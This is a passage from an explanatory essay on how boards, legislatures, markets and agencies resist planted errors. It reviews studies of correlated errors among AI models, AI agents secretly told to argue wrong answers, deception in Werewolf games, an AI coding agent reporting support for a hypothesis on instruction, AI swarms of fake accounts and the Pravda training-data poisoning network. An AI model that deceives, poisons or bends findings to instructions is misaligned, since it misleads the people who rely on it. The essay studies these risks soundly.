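Outsiders may find it harder to change a view that group members have reached together. Julia Minson and Jennifer Mueller (2012) asked people to make numerical estimates, either alone or in pairs, and then showed them other people's estimates. Pairs gave this outside input less weight than individuals did because they were more confident in their own answers. Giving it the same weight as individuals did would have made the pairs' final estimates more accurate.

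As with powerful individuals, this confidence helps a group resist persuasion but also makes it less likely to correct an error it has already accepted. However, Minson and Mueller studied pairs making estimates, so their findings may not apply to boards making policy.

Groups may treat an AI system's recommendations differently. In 2023, Chun-Wei Chiang and colleagues compared how individuals and groups used an AI model to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend. The groups relied on the model more than the individuals did, whether it was right or wrong, but they were more confident than the individuals when they overruled a wrong recommendation.

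This seems to conflict with the result for pairs, but the advisers were different. The pairs had no particular reason to think that other participants knew more than they did, whereas a group may see an AI model as an expert or as a convenient way to settle an argument. If that holds for other decisions, a board would not protect against a bad recommendation from its own software, and might follow it more readily than a mayor would. But one study of predictions about defendants is weak evidence for such a broad conclusion. The model also gave its recommendation without arguing for it, so the study provides little evidence about how a group would respond to an AI that kept trying to persuade it.

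A colleague can also give a second opinion. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) describes three experiments in which people working alone made decisions with an AI model's recommendation. When they always saw a second opinion, they followed wrong recommendations less often but rejected more of the right ones. It made no difference whether the second opinion came from a person or another AI model. Second opinions seem to have made people warier of the AI model in general but no better at recognizing its mistakes. When people could decide when to ask a peer, they sometimes avoided wrong recommendations without rejecting more of the right ones.

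People are most likely to ask for a second opinion when they feel unsure, so a skilled persuader who is trying to mislead them can make them less likely to ask by making them feel confident.

### Discussions among AI agents

Researchers have also tested planted errors in groups with only AI agents. These experiments are easy to repeat and control, but they provide analogies to human groups, not evidence about people.

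In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026) had one AI agent answer questions after reading the opinions of five others. They secretly instructed some of the five to argue for a wrong answer. For most models, accuracy fell little when one or two agents did this, but it fell sharply when three did. Longer arguments for the wrong answer also reduced accuracy more, even when they came from a single agent.

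One agent made the decision and the others did not vote, so the setup resembles a mayor with five advisers more than a board. Unlike these agents, a person might also know from past experience which advisers to distrust. Most of the experiments used older models such as GPT-4o, so the exact threshold may not apply to current ones.

An adviser that argues hard for an error at least draws attention to itself. In *Persuasive and Compliant Tendencies Predict Group Decision-Making in Humans and Language Models* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026), AI models played Werewolf, a party game in which a few players, the werewolves, secretly work against the rest, who try to identify them and vote them out. A questionnaire had first measured how assertive or accommodating each model was. The werewolves won 45% of games in the two line-ups where accommodating models played them, but only 10% in the two where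 assertive models did.

Each line-up played only 20 games, and the models differed in other ways besides their manner. He and colleagues also ran 20 games in which one person joined seven AI models. The werewolves won eight of the ten games in which the person was on their side, but ten games are too few to show why. If people are also slow to suspect an agreeable participant, a board could easily fail to suspect an AI assistant that supports almost everything its members say and disagrees only about the forecast the contract depends on.

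## What if the members all rely on the same AI or the same source?

Board members can catch each other's mistakes only if they don't all make the same ones. Suppose the parking contract is 300 pages long and each of the five members asks the same chatbot for a summary. If the chatbot leaves out the penalty clause, nobody at the meeting knows about it. The decision is still distributed, because the city's charter requires three votes, but the five members know no more about the clause than a mayor who had asked the same chatbot. A shared consultant, newspaper or informant can have the same effect.

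### How many independent judges does a group contain?

A standard statistical formula converts a group whose errors overlap into an equivalent number of independent judges. Let n be the number of members and r the average correlation between two members' errors. At r = 0 members err independently, and at r = 1 they always err together. The effective number of independent judges is

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r).

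The formula comes from averaging estimates. When n equally accurate people err independently, their errors partly cancel, and the variance of their average (a measure of how far it tends to miss) is 1/n of one person's. Errors with a positive correlation r cancel less, so the variance is (1 + (n − 1) × r) / n of one person's.

| Average correlation (r) | Board of 5 | Legislature of 100 | Electorate of 60,000 |
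|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 100 | 60,000 |
| 0.05 | 4.2 | 16.8 | 20.0 |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Adding members never raises the effective number above 1/r. At r = 0.2, a hundred legislators count as about five independent judges, and 60,000 voters count as only slightly more.

Some overlap is harmless. Krishna Ladha showed in 1992 that Condorcet's theorem can hold without full independence between votes. As a group grows, its majority still becomes almost certain to be right if the average correlation between votes is low enough.

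The effective number is only a rough guide to votes, but the earlier calculation for independent members is easy to adapt. Suppose a shared source moves all five board members together half the time, and they judge independently the rest of the time. At q = 0.30, the company wins 30% of the time when they move together and 16% when they don't, so it wins 23% of the time. A board of eleven would have a risk of 19%, compared with 8% if its members always judged independently. However many members the city added, the risk would never fall below 15%, because half the time the whole board would have a 30% chance of going wrong.

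Sharing a source moves a board's odds closer to the mayor's, which can also help the board. At q = 0.60, the same overlap lowers the company's chance of success from 68% to 64%. But if all five members rely on one consultant, the company can direct every attempt at that consultant, just as it could at a lone mayor.

A committee's resistance to persuasion depends on the number of separate sources behind a majority. Suppose three of the five members rely entirely on one chatbot and the other two have their own sources. The chatbot's answer then determines every vote, and the company wins 30% of the time. If each of the three sources had one vote instead, the company would need two of them and would win 22% of the time. Guillermo Owen argued more generally in 1986 that an indirect vote, as in an electoral college, can be more reliable than a direct one when voters fall into groups that err together.

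### One informant behind many reports

In October 2002, American intelligence agencies told Congress in a joint estimate that Iraq had mobile facilities for making biological weapons. Both houses voted that month to authorize war. In February 2003, Colin Powell, the secretary of state, repeated the claim to the UN Security Council and attributed it to four sources. Investigators found no such facilities after the invasion.

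A presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb reported in 2005 that the claim rested almost entirely on one Iraqi chemical engineer, code-named Curveball. German intelligence interviewed him and passed the results to American military intelligence, which circulated almost 100 reports from him between January 2000 and September 2001. Because all of these reports came from one man, they count as the view of a single judge.

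The other three sources added little. One provided a single report and later took it back. Military intelligence had labelled another a fabricator in May 2002, but his claims still appeared in the estimate and Powell's speech. The Germans did not let American officers question Curveball before the war, so the agencies could not easily check his claims. The CIA withdrew his reports in 2004, and he admitted in 2011 that he had lied.

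On paper, this decision was widely distributed among a president, several intelligence agencies and 535 members of Congress, but on this question nearly all of them were relying on one man. The case for war had other parts, so Congress might well have voted the same way without him. He seems to have been trying to get asylum in Germany, not to start a war, but someone who wanted one could have deliberately exploited the same weakness.

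### Errors that AI systems share

Members could try to avoid a single source by using chatbots from different companies, but this helps only if the chatbots make different mistakes. Researchers have measured how much AI systems' errors overlap. The results in this part cover only what the systems produce, not what people decide.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a second set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. People would probably also choose the same wrong answer more often than chance, because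 some wrong answers are more tempting than others.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula for the effective number to nine models from seven companies. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the one most of 100 people had chosen. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine models counted as about 2.2 independent judges, and no number of similar models would count as more than 2.6. Using only the best model from each company lowered the effective number to 1.9.

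Panels of ten people were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges across three such tasks. That comparison favours people because it treats the human majority's answer as correct, so it doesn't count mistakes that most people made. The models' majority vote was 0.2 percentage points more accurate than the best single model on one task and less accurate on the other two.

Agreement among AI models is weaker evidence when they share errors. When all nine of Kohli's models gave the same answer, it was wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent models of the same accuracy would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, point out that a user can't tell from a panel's unanimity whether every adviser is right or every adviser is wrong. Suppose a board member asks five chatbots about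 the contract, each right 70% of the time, and all five recommend it. The recommendation is 99% likely to be right if they err independently, but only 70% likely if they always err together.

Twenty advisers who almost never disagree on hard questions are probably not independent, so a lack of dissent can even be a warning. In the model by Sasahara and colleagues, the majority of twenty independent advisers who are each right 90% of the time is almost certain to be right, yet at least two of the advisers disagree with the rest 61% of the time.

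The highest correlation comes from forecasting. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini for the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, which makes the three models equivalent to about 1.2 independent judges. Spiro compares this with a typical correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 among people, but that range comes from earlier research on different questions. The measure also counts bad luck as shared error, because when an unlikely event happens, every sensible forecaster will have given it a low probability. The true gap between models and people is probably smaller than the comparison suggests.

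AI systems may also suggest a narrow range of ideas. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests, such as to write a metaphor about time. Answers from different models were 71 to 82% similar on average, on a computer measure of meaning. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that answers to the same request will share a topic and vocabulary even if their ideas differ. When they compared answers that expressed different ideas, 20 to 32% of the pairs still scored above 80%, the mark Jiang's team used as a sign of convergence. Pairs in the original study passed that mark two to three times as often, so shared topic and vocabulary explain only part of the similarity.

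Neither team collected answers from people for comparison. Kim and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wenger and Kenett that did so for creative tasks and found that AI answers were much more alike than human ones. Newer models still give some answers far more often than others. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 80% of 750 metaphors about time from 15 recent models compared it to a river. They also found that changing the prompt reliably produced more variety. If board members each asked a different chatbot for the main objection to the contract, they might all get the same one, but asking for ten objections could give them more variety.

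AI systems can also be as varied as experts. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026), two AI agents each made 20 separate attempts to determine whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, a question 73 research teams had already studied. One agent, Codex, used methods about as varied as the human teams'. The other, Claude Code, ran nearly three times as many analyses. Both agents' estimates were broadly in line with the human teams' estimates.

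Their conclusions changed more easily than their methods. When the researchers told Claude Code to look for results that supported the hypothesis, it reported support in 90% of its attempts, up from 10%, although its estimates hardly changed. Someone who could add an instruction to the board's shared software might therefore change the software's recommendations without changing any of its figures.

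### Do people's decisions become more alike?

Errors that AI systems share can harm a group's decision only if its members adopt them. The evidence on whether people do is more limited and more mixed.

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 100 people wrote essays on whether money leads to happiness, and 55 of them, chosen at random, could use an AI system. Extensive use was associated with a nearly 70% increase in essays that took neither side. But participants chose how much to use the system, and those without a firm opinion may have used it more. A drift towards neutrality would also not help a persuader who wanted people to say yes.

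Abdulhai and colleagues also examined peer reviews from a leading AI conference in 2026, citing an estimate that AI systems wrote or heavily edited 21% of them. The AI-generated reviews gave scores that were one point higher on average and put less weight on the clarity and significance of the research. If reviewers chose to use AI independently of each other, about a fifth of papers with four reviewers would get at least two such reviews. Those papers would have fewer independent judges than the conference intended, and neither the authors nor the organizers could easily tell.

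Individuals may not notice the loss of variety either. *The convergence paradox* describes a study in which individual stories became more creative while the whole set became less varied. Writers could see that their own stories had improved, but they couldn't see the loss of variety without reading all the others.

Members who produce similar text may still think differently. Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, studied code that contestants submitted to Kaggle, a site for data science competitions. The text of the submissions had become more alike, but Burtch found no evidence that contestants had converged on the same approaches.

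Spiro looked for AI influence on human forecasts using 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. The forecasts moved towards what AI models later predicted, but movement towards the true outcome explained the shift. The test was weak, with only a 23% chance of detecting an influence of the estimated size. These forecasters were also far more accurate than the models in the study, so they had little reason to copy them, whereas a council member with no knowledge of traffic forecasting has more reason to.

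People also tend to overlook correlations between their sources. Sasahara and colleagues cite experiments in which individuals and small groups often treated correlated signals as independent, even when doing so could mislead them.

The effect on a whole society depends on how many people use the same few systems. Over a billion people use AI language models every week, according to Abdulhai and colleagues. A 2025 estimate is that three companies supplied 88% of the use that businesses bought through programming interfaces. Even if those three had equal shares, two of these requests picked at random would go to the same company about a quarter of the time. Errors shared by different companies' models would add to the overlap.

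Comparable figures for officials are scarce. Abdulhai and colleagues mention AI-generated speeches in the British parliament, but such examples don't show how many members use AI or whether they use the same system. Members may not know that they rely on AI, because an aide or consultant may have used it for them.

### Many accounts with one operator

The overlap described so far is accidental, though a persuader could exploit it. A persuader can also deliberately make dependent voices look independent. The people who fabricated the public comments described earlier did this with ordinary tools. Schroeder and colleagues argue in a 2026 *Science* paper on AI swarms that AI agents could do it much better.

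Platforms usually detect coordinated accounts by looking for behaviour that is too similar to be independent. A swarm could avoid detection by giving each account its own slang, photographs and posting times. The accounts would then look uncorrelated, although one operator decided what they all supported. A thousand of them would look to a reader like a thousand separate judges, even though they would count as only one in the formula.

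The swarm could also choose where to place its accounts. Schroeder and colleagues expect agents to map social networks and spread the same claim in communities that have little contact with each other. If drivers, cyclists and shopkeepers all seemed to favour the parking contract, voters might find this more convincing than support from the same number of people who were all drivers, because the three groups would not seem to share a source. If real residents repeated the claim, the operator would be harder to trace.

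A fake crowd could become a shared source for AI systems, which learn from text on the web. Schroeder and colleagues describe a pro-Kremlin network called Pravda that copies articles across hundreds of websites. The sites are hard to use and have few human visitors, so they seem to be aimed mainly at programs that collect training data. If a model learned a false claim from them, chatbots using that model could repeat it to people who had never seen the sites.

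Only parts of this have happened so far. Schroeder and colleagues cite experiments in which language models changed firmly held beliefs. They also cite deepfakes (realistic AI-made images, audio or video of real people) and fabricated news outlets in the 2024 election campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States. The Pravda sites exist too, though their purpose is inferred from how they look. The rest is a forecast that thousands of agents will coordinate with little human help, test millions of messages and create a false consensus strong enough to shift opinion. Nobody has yet documented a swarm that changed the result of a vote.

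Defending against fake crowds could also centralize information. Schroeder and colleagues warn that if AI-written posts fill people's feeds, users and ranking algorithms may fall back on signs of trust such as follower counts and verification badges. Attention would then concentrate on celebrities, politicians and large brands, leaving voters dependent on fewer real people even as they saw fewer fake accounts.

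### One accurate adviser for everyone

Sharing an AI system can still be worthwhile if it is accurate enough. Suppose the board has five members, each with a 30% chance of being wrong about the contract when working alone, and a chatbot is wrong 20% of the time. Each member would be right more often by following the chatbot, but if they all did, the board would be wrong 20% of the time, compared with 16% when its members judge independently and the majority decides. To improve the board's decisions, the chatbot would have to be wrong less than 16% of the time, or less than 8% if the board had eleven members.

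*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves a related result for two firms that each hire one person. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a shared algorithm that is more accurate. If both use the algorithm, the firm that hires second gets the next name on the same list, whereas if it ranked the candidates itself, it could still get its own first choice. In some cases, both firms rationally choose the algorithm and yet hire worse people on average than if neither had used it. This is a mathematical model of competing employers, not evidence about how boards vote, but it shows that users can do worse overall by relying on the same algorithm, even when it is more accurate than their own judgment.

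One argument for sharing an AI is that people's errors already overlap. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) gives the example of hiring managers, who tend to overrate attractive candidates. If a common source already moves the board together half the time, the board's risk of a wrong decision is 23%, and relying on a chatbot that is wrong 20% of the time would lower it.

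Hedden and Raghavan also argue that bias may be easier to find and remove in one algorithm than in many. If a widely used model made a false claim, its developer could correct the claim for every board that relied on the model. In experiments, AI systems have argued people out of conspiracy theories, which suggests that such corrections could persuade people too. However, nobody appears to have tested whether a shared AI system can correct the same error across many decision-making bodies.

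A shared system can also combine many judgments. In Hedden and Raghavan's hiring simulations, firms made the best hires when they shared the average of all their separate estimates of each candidate, worse hires when each used its own estimate, and the worst when they all shared a single estimate. The average did well because it used every firm's independent information, which someone still had to collect. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) concludes that shared algorithms do not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in the kind of hiring market it models.

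Hedden and Raghavan find the objection about learning most compelling. In their simulations, people chose between two options by looking at past results. Society identified the better option more often when people formed separate groups that did not share results with one another. For example, if every city follows the same advice to reject a new parking system, no city finds out whether it would have worked.

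These models also leave out persuaders. An AI system that is right about 95% of ordinary contracts may do much worse on one that someone has written to mislead it. The company can privately test versions of its proposal on the same chatbot the board uses until the chatbot recommends one. AI models from different developers share many errors, so a version that misleads one may also mislead others.

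Suppose a hundred cities are considering the same bad contract. If each city follows its own adviser, and each adviser independently has a 10% chance of recommending the contract, about ten cities sign. If all hundred follow one AI system with the same 10% chance of error, the average is still ten, but either every city signs or none does. A company that finds wording that misleads the system therefore gets all hundred contracts. Correcting the system afterwards would improve its advice to every city, but it would not cancel the signed contracts.

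## How are planted errors found and reversed after a decision?

Suppose the company succeeds and the city signs the parking contract. As in the earlier comparison of a mayor with a referendum, the cost then depends partly on how soon the city can undo the mistake. If p is the chance that a persuader fools a decision structure, h is the harm per month, and T is the number of months until somebody reverses the decision, the expected loss is

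p × h × T.

In the earlier calculations, the company had a 30% chance of winning over a mayor and a 16% chance of winning over a five-member board. The expected loss can still be smaller with the mayor if the mayor cancels a bad contract sooner. Suppose the contract loses $1 million a month. A mayor who can cancel it alone takes five months to notice the loss and act, so the expected loss is 0.30 × 5, or $1.5 million. The board's members have defended the contract in public and take a year to find three votes against it, so the expected loss is 0.16 × 12, or about $1.9 million.

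If there is a 5% chance each month that someone finds the error and cancels the contract, it lasts 20 months on average. At 10%, it lasts 10 months. Doubling the monthly chance of correction therefore saves as much as halving the chance of being fooled.

### Decisions that nobody can undo

Now suppose the company persuades the city to demolish a tram depot that would cost $50 million to replace. Discovering the mistake a day after the demolition doesn't help, so only the chance of being fooled matters. The expected loss is $15 million with the mayor and $8 million with the board. A decision to go to war is similarly hard to undo. The CIA withdrew Curveball's reports only after the invasion of Iraq.

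Many decisions can be only partly reversed. If S is the part of the loss that a reversal cannot recover, the expected loss is p × (S + h × T). If the parking contract has a $6 million cancellation fee, the mayor's expected loss is 0.30 × (6 + 5), or $3.3 million, and the board's is 0.16 × (6 + 12), or $2.9 million. The board's expected loss is lower whenever the fee is above $3 million. A company that expects the city to discover its deception has a good reason to ask for a high fee.

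### Courts, elections, the press and rival agencies

A distributed structure has more people who might notice an error, but it often needs more of them to agree before it can undo one. No study appears to have measured how long democracies and autocracies take to reverse comparable mistakes, so the evidence is indirect.

*Budgetary change in authoritarian and democratic regimes* (Baumgartner, Carammia and colleagues, 2017) describes two opposing effects. An autocrat can act quickly because he faces fewer checks, but he may learn about problems late because he hears less from voters, parties and a free press. A government that learns late would probably leave most spending almost unchanged for years, then make a few drastic changes. China's strict Covid controls followed roughly this pattern. The government kept them for almost three years, then dropped most of them within weeks in late 2022,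 after protests.

To see which effect is larger, Baumgartner and colleagues analysed yearly budget changes in four countries during freer and less free periods. They used L-kurtosis, a statistic that is 0.123 for a bell curve and higher when most changes are tiny and a few are huge.

| Country | Less free period | Freer period |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 0.354 | 0.321 |
| Russia | 0.515 | 0.446 |
| Turkey | 0.706 | 0.657 |
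| Malta | 0.652 (British rule) | 0.569 (self-government), 0.483 (after independence) |

Budgets jumped less in the freer periods in all four countries, but the differences are modest. Turkey's budget was more erratic in its free years than Russia's in its least free ones. In Brazil, ordinary kurtosis, which depends more on extreme values, gave the opposite result. A sudden change in spending may also be a new mistake rather than the late correction of an old one.

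Baumgartner and colleagues note that earlier research on democracies found fewer jumps where institutions were more centralized. The advantage of the freer periods therefore probably comes from better information, not from more bodies that can block a change. This evidence suggests that a city would correct errors fastest if many people could report them but few had to agree to the correction.

Governments can also know about an error for years without reversing it. *Who Adjusts and When?* (Alesina, Ardagna and Trebbi, 2006) found that countries were more likely to bring large budget deficits and high inflation under control during a crisis, when a new government took office, and when the executive faced fewer constraints. The paper explains the delays as a war of attrition, in which two groups can each block a solution and each hopes the other will pay most of the cost.

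For example, suppose two factions on a council both want to cancel the parking contract. To pay the $6 million cancellation fee, one faction must cut $4 million from its favourite programmes and the other $2 million. Each month of delay costs each faction $0.5 million, but a faction saves $2 million if the other gives in first and accepts the larger cut. Each will therefore keep waiting while it sees more than a 25% chance that the other will give in within the next month. A mayor who could impose the cuts would cancel at once, though perhaps divide the cuts unfairly.

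Alesina and colleagues warn that these results do not show that one type of government is better overall, and that cause and effect are hard to separate. They attribute the effect of a new government to its fresh mandate. It may also help that new leaders don't need to defend their predecessors' decisions, which is an argument for elections as a way to correct errors.

Economic growth is a cruder measure, because it reflects much more than policy errors. According to Knutsen's *Playing the long game*, growth is far more volatile in autocracies, and China's Great Leap Forward is an example. After that campaign began in 1958, local officials reported record harvests that did not exist. When the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticized the policy in 1959, Mao dismissed him and continued it, and the famine killed tens of millions of people.

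A study of 179 countries between 1960 and 2010, described by the Harris School of Public Policy, found slower growth mainly in personalist regimes, where one leader dominates. Autocracies in which parties, legislatures or the military constrained the leader grew about as fast as democracies. This suggests that some checks can work without free elections, though the study did not measure how those countries corrected particular mistakes.

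A bad government can take a long time to remove under any system. Kellogg Insight's *Which Form of Government Is Best?* (2012) summarizes a model by Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin in which bad governments can last as long as good ones, but democracies adapt better than dictatorships.

### Who reports the error?

Courts, journalists and voters can act only on errors they hear about, and the first people to notice are often junior staff. Amy Edmondson's research on hospitals suggests that leaders can easily misread what these people report. In her 1996 study of eight hospital units, those whose nurses rated their leaders more highly had more recorded medication errors, the opposite of what she had expected. Interviews and observation suggested that these nurses were more willing to report errors, while nurses in other units feared blame. With so few units, the pattern could have other causes. Edmondson's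 1999 study of 51 teams at a manufacturing company found that teams whose members felt safe speaking up were also more likely to discuss their errors and ask for feedback.

Suppose one city department makes 10 mistakes and reports 80% of them, while another makes 20 and reports 20%. The mayor hears of eight mistakes from the better department and four from the worse one. If the mayor punishes the department that reports more, both will learn to report less. Fear then keeps bad news from the person who could act on it, as it does with autocrats' advisers.

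A long chain of command makes a warning less likely to reach the top. If a clerk's warning about the parking contract must pass through three people, and each passes it on 70% of the time, it reaches the mayor 34% of the time. If the warning could also come out through an auditor or a newspaper, and each of the three routes independently had a 34% chance of working, at least one would work 71% of the time.

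In Sah and Stiglitz's polyarchy, bad projects get through easily because any one evaluator can approve them. The same arrangement helps find errors, because any one person can raise the alarm. It also produces more false alarms, and a persuader could plant some to get a good decision reversed.

### Research communities and selective evidence

Scientists can correct errors by testing each other's claims, but sharing more results does not always help. *The communication structure of epistemic communities* (Zollman, 2007) simulates a community of scientists choosing between two options, such as an old medical treatment and a new one. The old treatment works half the time. The new one works slightly more often, but the scientists don't know whether it is slightly better or slightly worse. Each scientist tests whichever treatment seems better, sees the results of certain colleagues, and updates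 their beliefs by Bayes's rule.

Such a community can get stuck on the wrong answer. If a run of unlucky results convinces everyone that the new treatment is worse, they stop testing it, and no new evidence can correct the mistake. This is more likely when everyone sees the same results. When each scientist hears from only a few colleagues, some will probably keep testing the new treatment, and they can later persuade the others with their results. Zollman found that sparse communication made communities more reliable in some conditions, but also slower to reach the right answer.

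Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, 2015) found that the benefit of sparse communication disappears under many other settings of the model. It remains only when the question is hard because there are few scientists, the studies are small or the treatments are nearly equally effective.

*How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) added policymakers and a propagandist to the model. The policymakers start out doubting the new treatment, run no tests of their own, and hear from some of the scientists. The propagandist sees all the scientists' results and sends the policymakers only those that make the new treatment look worse. He invents no results and has no influence on the scientists. Under many settings, the scientists reached the right answer while the policymakers became almost certain of the wrong one.

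The tobacco industry used this method in 1954, when its research committee sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers a pamphlet that emphasized favourable studies and questioned the evidence that smoking causes cancer.

A calculation with one of the model's settings shows how true results can mislead. Twenty scientists each give the new treatment to ten patients, and it works 55% of the time. By chance, 26% of such studies have more failures than successes, so the propagandist has about five studies to share per round. A policymaker who hears directly from ten scientists sees, on average, ten more successes than failures. The propagandist's five studies contain about 16 more failures than successes, so the policymaker counts about six more failures than successes in total and moves towards the wrong answer.

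This policymaker has already heard about roughly half of the propagandist's studies. If the policymaker recognized the repeats, successes would outnumber failures by about two, and the policymaker would slowly learn the truth. Someone who heard from only five scientists would still go wrong, even if they recognized the repeats. Weatherall and colleagues also found in their simulations that removing repeats weakened the propagandist but didn't change the general pattern.

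Larger studies leave a propagandist with fewer misleading results to share. With 100 patients per study, about 13% of studies favor the wrong conclusion, and with 1,000 almost none do. Adding scientists may not help, because a policymaker who still hears from only ten of them gets no more direct evidence, while the propagandist has more studies to choose from.

A propagandist can also pay for honest research and publish only the results he likes. If he can afford to test 1,000 patients, one large study would almost certainly favour the new treatment. But if he runs 1,000 studies with one patient each, the treatment will fail in about 450 of them, and he can publish those.

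Sparse communication may protect the scientists but leave policymakers worse off, because it prolongs the scientific debate. When the propagandist's evidence outweighs what policymakers hear from scientists, every extra round moves policymakers further from the truth. In a version of the model where a well-meaning journalist reported one result for each side in every round, policymakers took longer to accept the better treatment.

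If twenty cities had tried the parking system, the company could send the board accurate reports from only the few where the system happened to save money. AI would make it easy to search every city's records and write up each favourable case. But the policymakers in the model are unusually trusting, because they treat whatever the propagandist sends as a fair sample. The judge in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example knew what the prosecutor wanted and took it into account. A board that suspected the company of choosing its examples would give them less weight.

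### Manipulating a prediction market

A prediction market lets people bet on an event, such as whether the parking contract will lose money in its first year. If a share that pays $1 when the event happens sells for 60 cents, the price implies a probability of about 60%. In theory, such a market corrects planted errors by itself, because anyone who thinks the price is wrong can expect to profit by betting against it.

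Early laboratory experiments supported this idea. In 2006, Robin Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter gave some traders an incentive to push the price up. Those traders made higher offers, but the others adjusted for this, and the price remained as accurate as before. *Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?* (Oprea and Porter, 2008) tested people who based their forecasts only on the market's prices. Some traders tried to mislead these observers, but there was no evidence that the observers' forecasts became less accurate.

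A larger experiment outside the laboratory found effects that lasted for months. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, studied 817 markets on Manifold, a website where users bet with a special currency they could convert into donations to charity. In each market, they randomly pushed the price up 5 percentage points, pushed it down 5 points or did nothing. No bet cost more than the equivalent of $2.

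| Time after the bets | Gap between markets pushed up and markets pushed down |
|---|---|
| At once | 10 points |
| 7 days | 7.5 points |
| 30 days | 6.9 points |
| 60 days | 5.6 points |

Other traders pushed prices back, but they had undone only a quarter of the effect after a week and less than half after two months, possibly because traders learn from the price itself. Someone who sees it rise from 50% to 55% may assume that another trader knows something and decide not to bet against the change.

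Markets with more traders recovered faster. In those with an above-median number of traders, 33% of the effect disappeared in a week, compared with 17% in the others. Recovery also seemed faster when the same question appeared on Metaculus, another forecasting site, where traders could see an estimate that the bets had not altered. In these markets, 47% of the effect disappeared in a week, compared with 23% in the rest, though this difference could be due to chance.

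A follow-up covered 110 markets whose currency users could exchange for dollars. The effect seemed to fade faster in these markets but was still visible after six days.

The markets in the main experiment were small, with an average of 27 traders when the researchers bet, so the results may not apply to the largest markets. A determined manipulator might also do better than Rasooly and Rozzi, who bet only once in each market. A company with a ten-year contract at stake could afford to keep betting. Its influence on the price would end when the market closed and paid out based on the actual outcome, but the board might have voted long before then.

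A persuader may be able to cause a bad decision without moving the market price, by making people distrust it. *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets* (Choo, Kaplan and Zultan, 2021) reports an experiment in which managers could use market prices to choose policies. When some traders were manipulators, the managers made too little use of the information in prices. Suspicion of manipulation led to worse choices even when nobody was manipulating the market. If the market correctly predicted that the parking contract would lose money, the company could benefit from spreading a rumour that someone had rigged the market.

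### Attacks on the correcting system itself

A persuader can damage trust in elections and courts in a similar way. Farrell and Schneier distinguish between common political knowledge, which people broadly agree on, and contested political knowledge, which they disagree about. Democracies benefit from disagreement about policy, because competing parties bring different ideas to a problem. But democracies also need people to broadly agree on how elections work and that votes count. An attack that makes people doubt an election result or the accuracy of a census turns common knowledge into contested knowledge.

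The same reasoning seems to apply to courts, although Farrell and Schneier do not use them as an example. If half the city believes the judges are corrupt, a ruling that the company lied may convince only the other half. Councillors who depend on the doubters' votes then have less reason to cancel the contract.

An attack that creates distrust affects many decisions at once. Suppose a city makes four mistakes a year, each of which costs $1 million a month and takes six months to reverse. Those mistakes cost the city $24 million. If distrust doubles the time needed to reverse each one, the same four mistakes cost $48 million.

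Autocracies have the opposite weakness, because they are in danger when citizens learn how many others are discontented. Before the Arab Spring, the Tunisian government required everyone to support the regime in public. Facebook then let people tell each other how much they detested their rulers, and after an initial incident, citizens quickly organized mass demonstrations. A ruler who suppresses such information to protect himself also makes his own errors harder to correct.

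Farrell and Schneier offer a way to classify weaknesses but do not measure how long distrust delays the correction of a mistake. Research on the survival of governments provides some indirect support. Using data on 202 countries from 1900 to 2024, Chong and Gradstein found that political polarization destabilizes democracies more than autocracies, although polarization has many causes besides deliberate attacks.

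Damage to the system that corrects errors can also be hard to repair. Bianchi reports in *The Myth of Democratic Resilience* that almost all countries that have gone from democracy to authoritarian rule and back since 1994 failed to sustain their recoveries. One reason is that new governments have an incentive to keep the powers their predecessors took. A persuader who helped a leader weaken the courts could therefore leave a country slower to correct its mistakes long after voters had removed that leader.

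## Which procedures make a structure harder to manipulate, and what do they cost?

Bad decisions take time to reverse, and some can't be reversed, so organizations also use procedures meant to stop a persuader before anyone approves a decision. Each procedure addresses a particular weakness, and several stop working once people treat them as a formality.

### The video call at Arup

In mid-January 2024, a finance employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message that seemed to come from the firm's chief financial officer. The message said that the company needed a secret transaction, according to the South China Morning Post's *UK multinational Arup confirmed as victim of HK$200 million deepfake scam*. The employee was suspicious at first, but then he joined a video call that seemed to include the officer and several other people. Becker's Hospital Review's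 *How a deepfake CFO scammed a company out of $25M* reports that he dropped his doubts because they looked and sounded like colleagues he recognized.

Everyone else on the call was fake. The employee made 15 transfers totaling HK$200 million (about US$25.6 million) to five bank accounts over about a week. He discovered the fraud only when he checked with head office.

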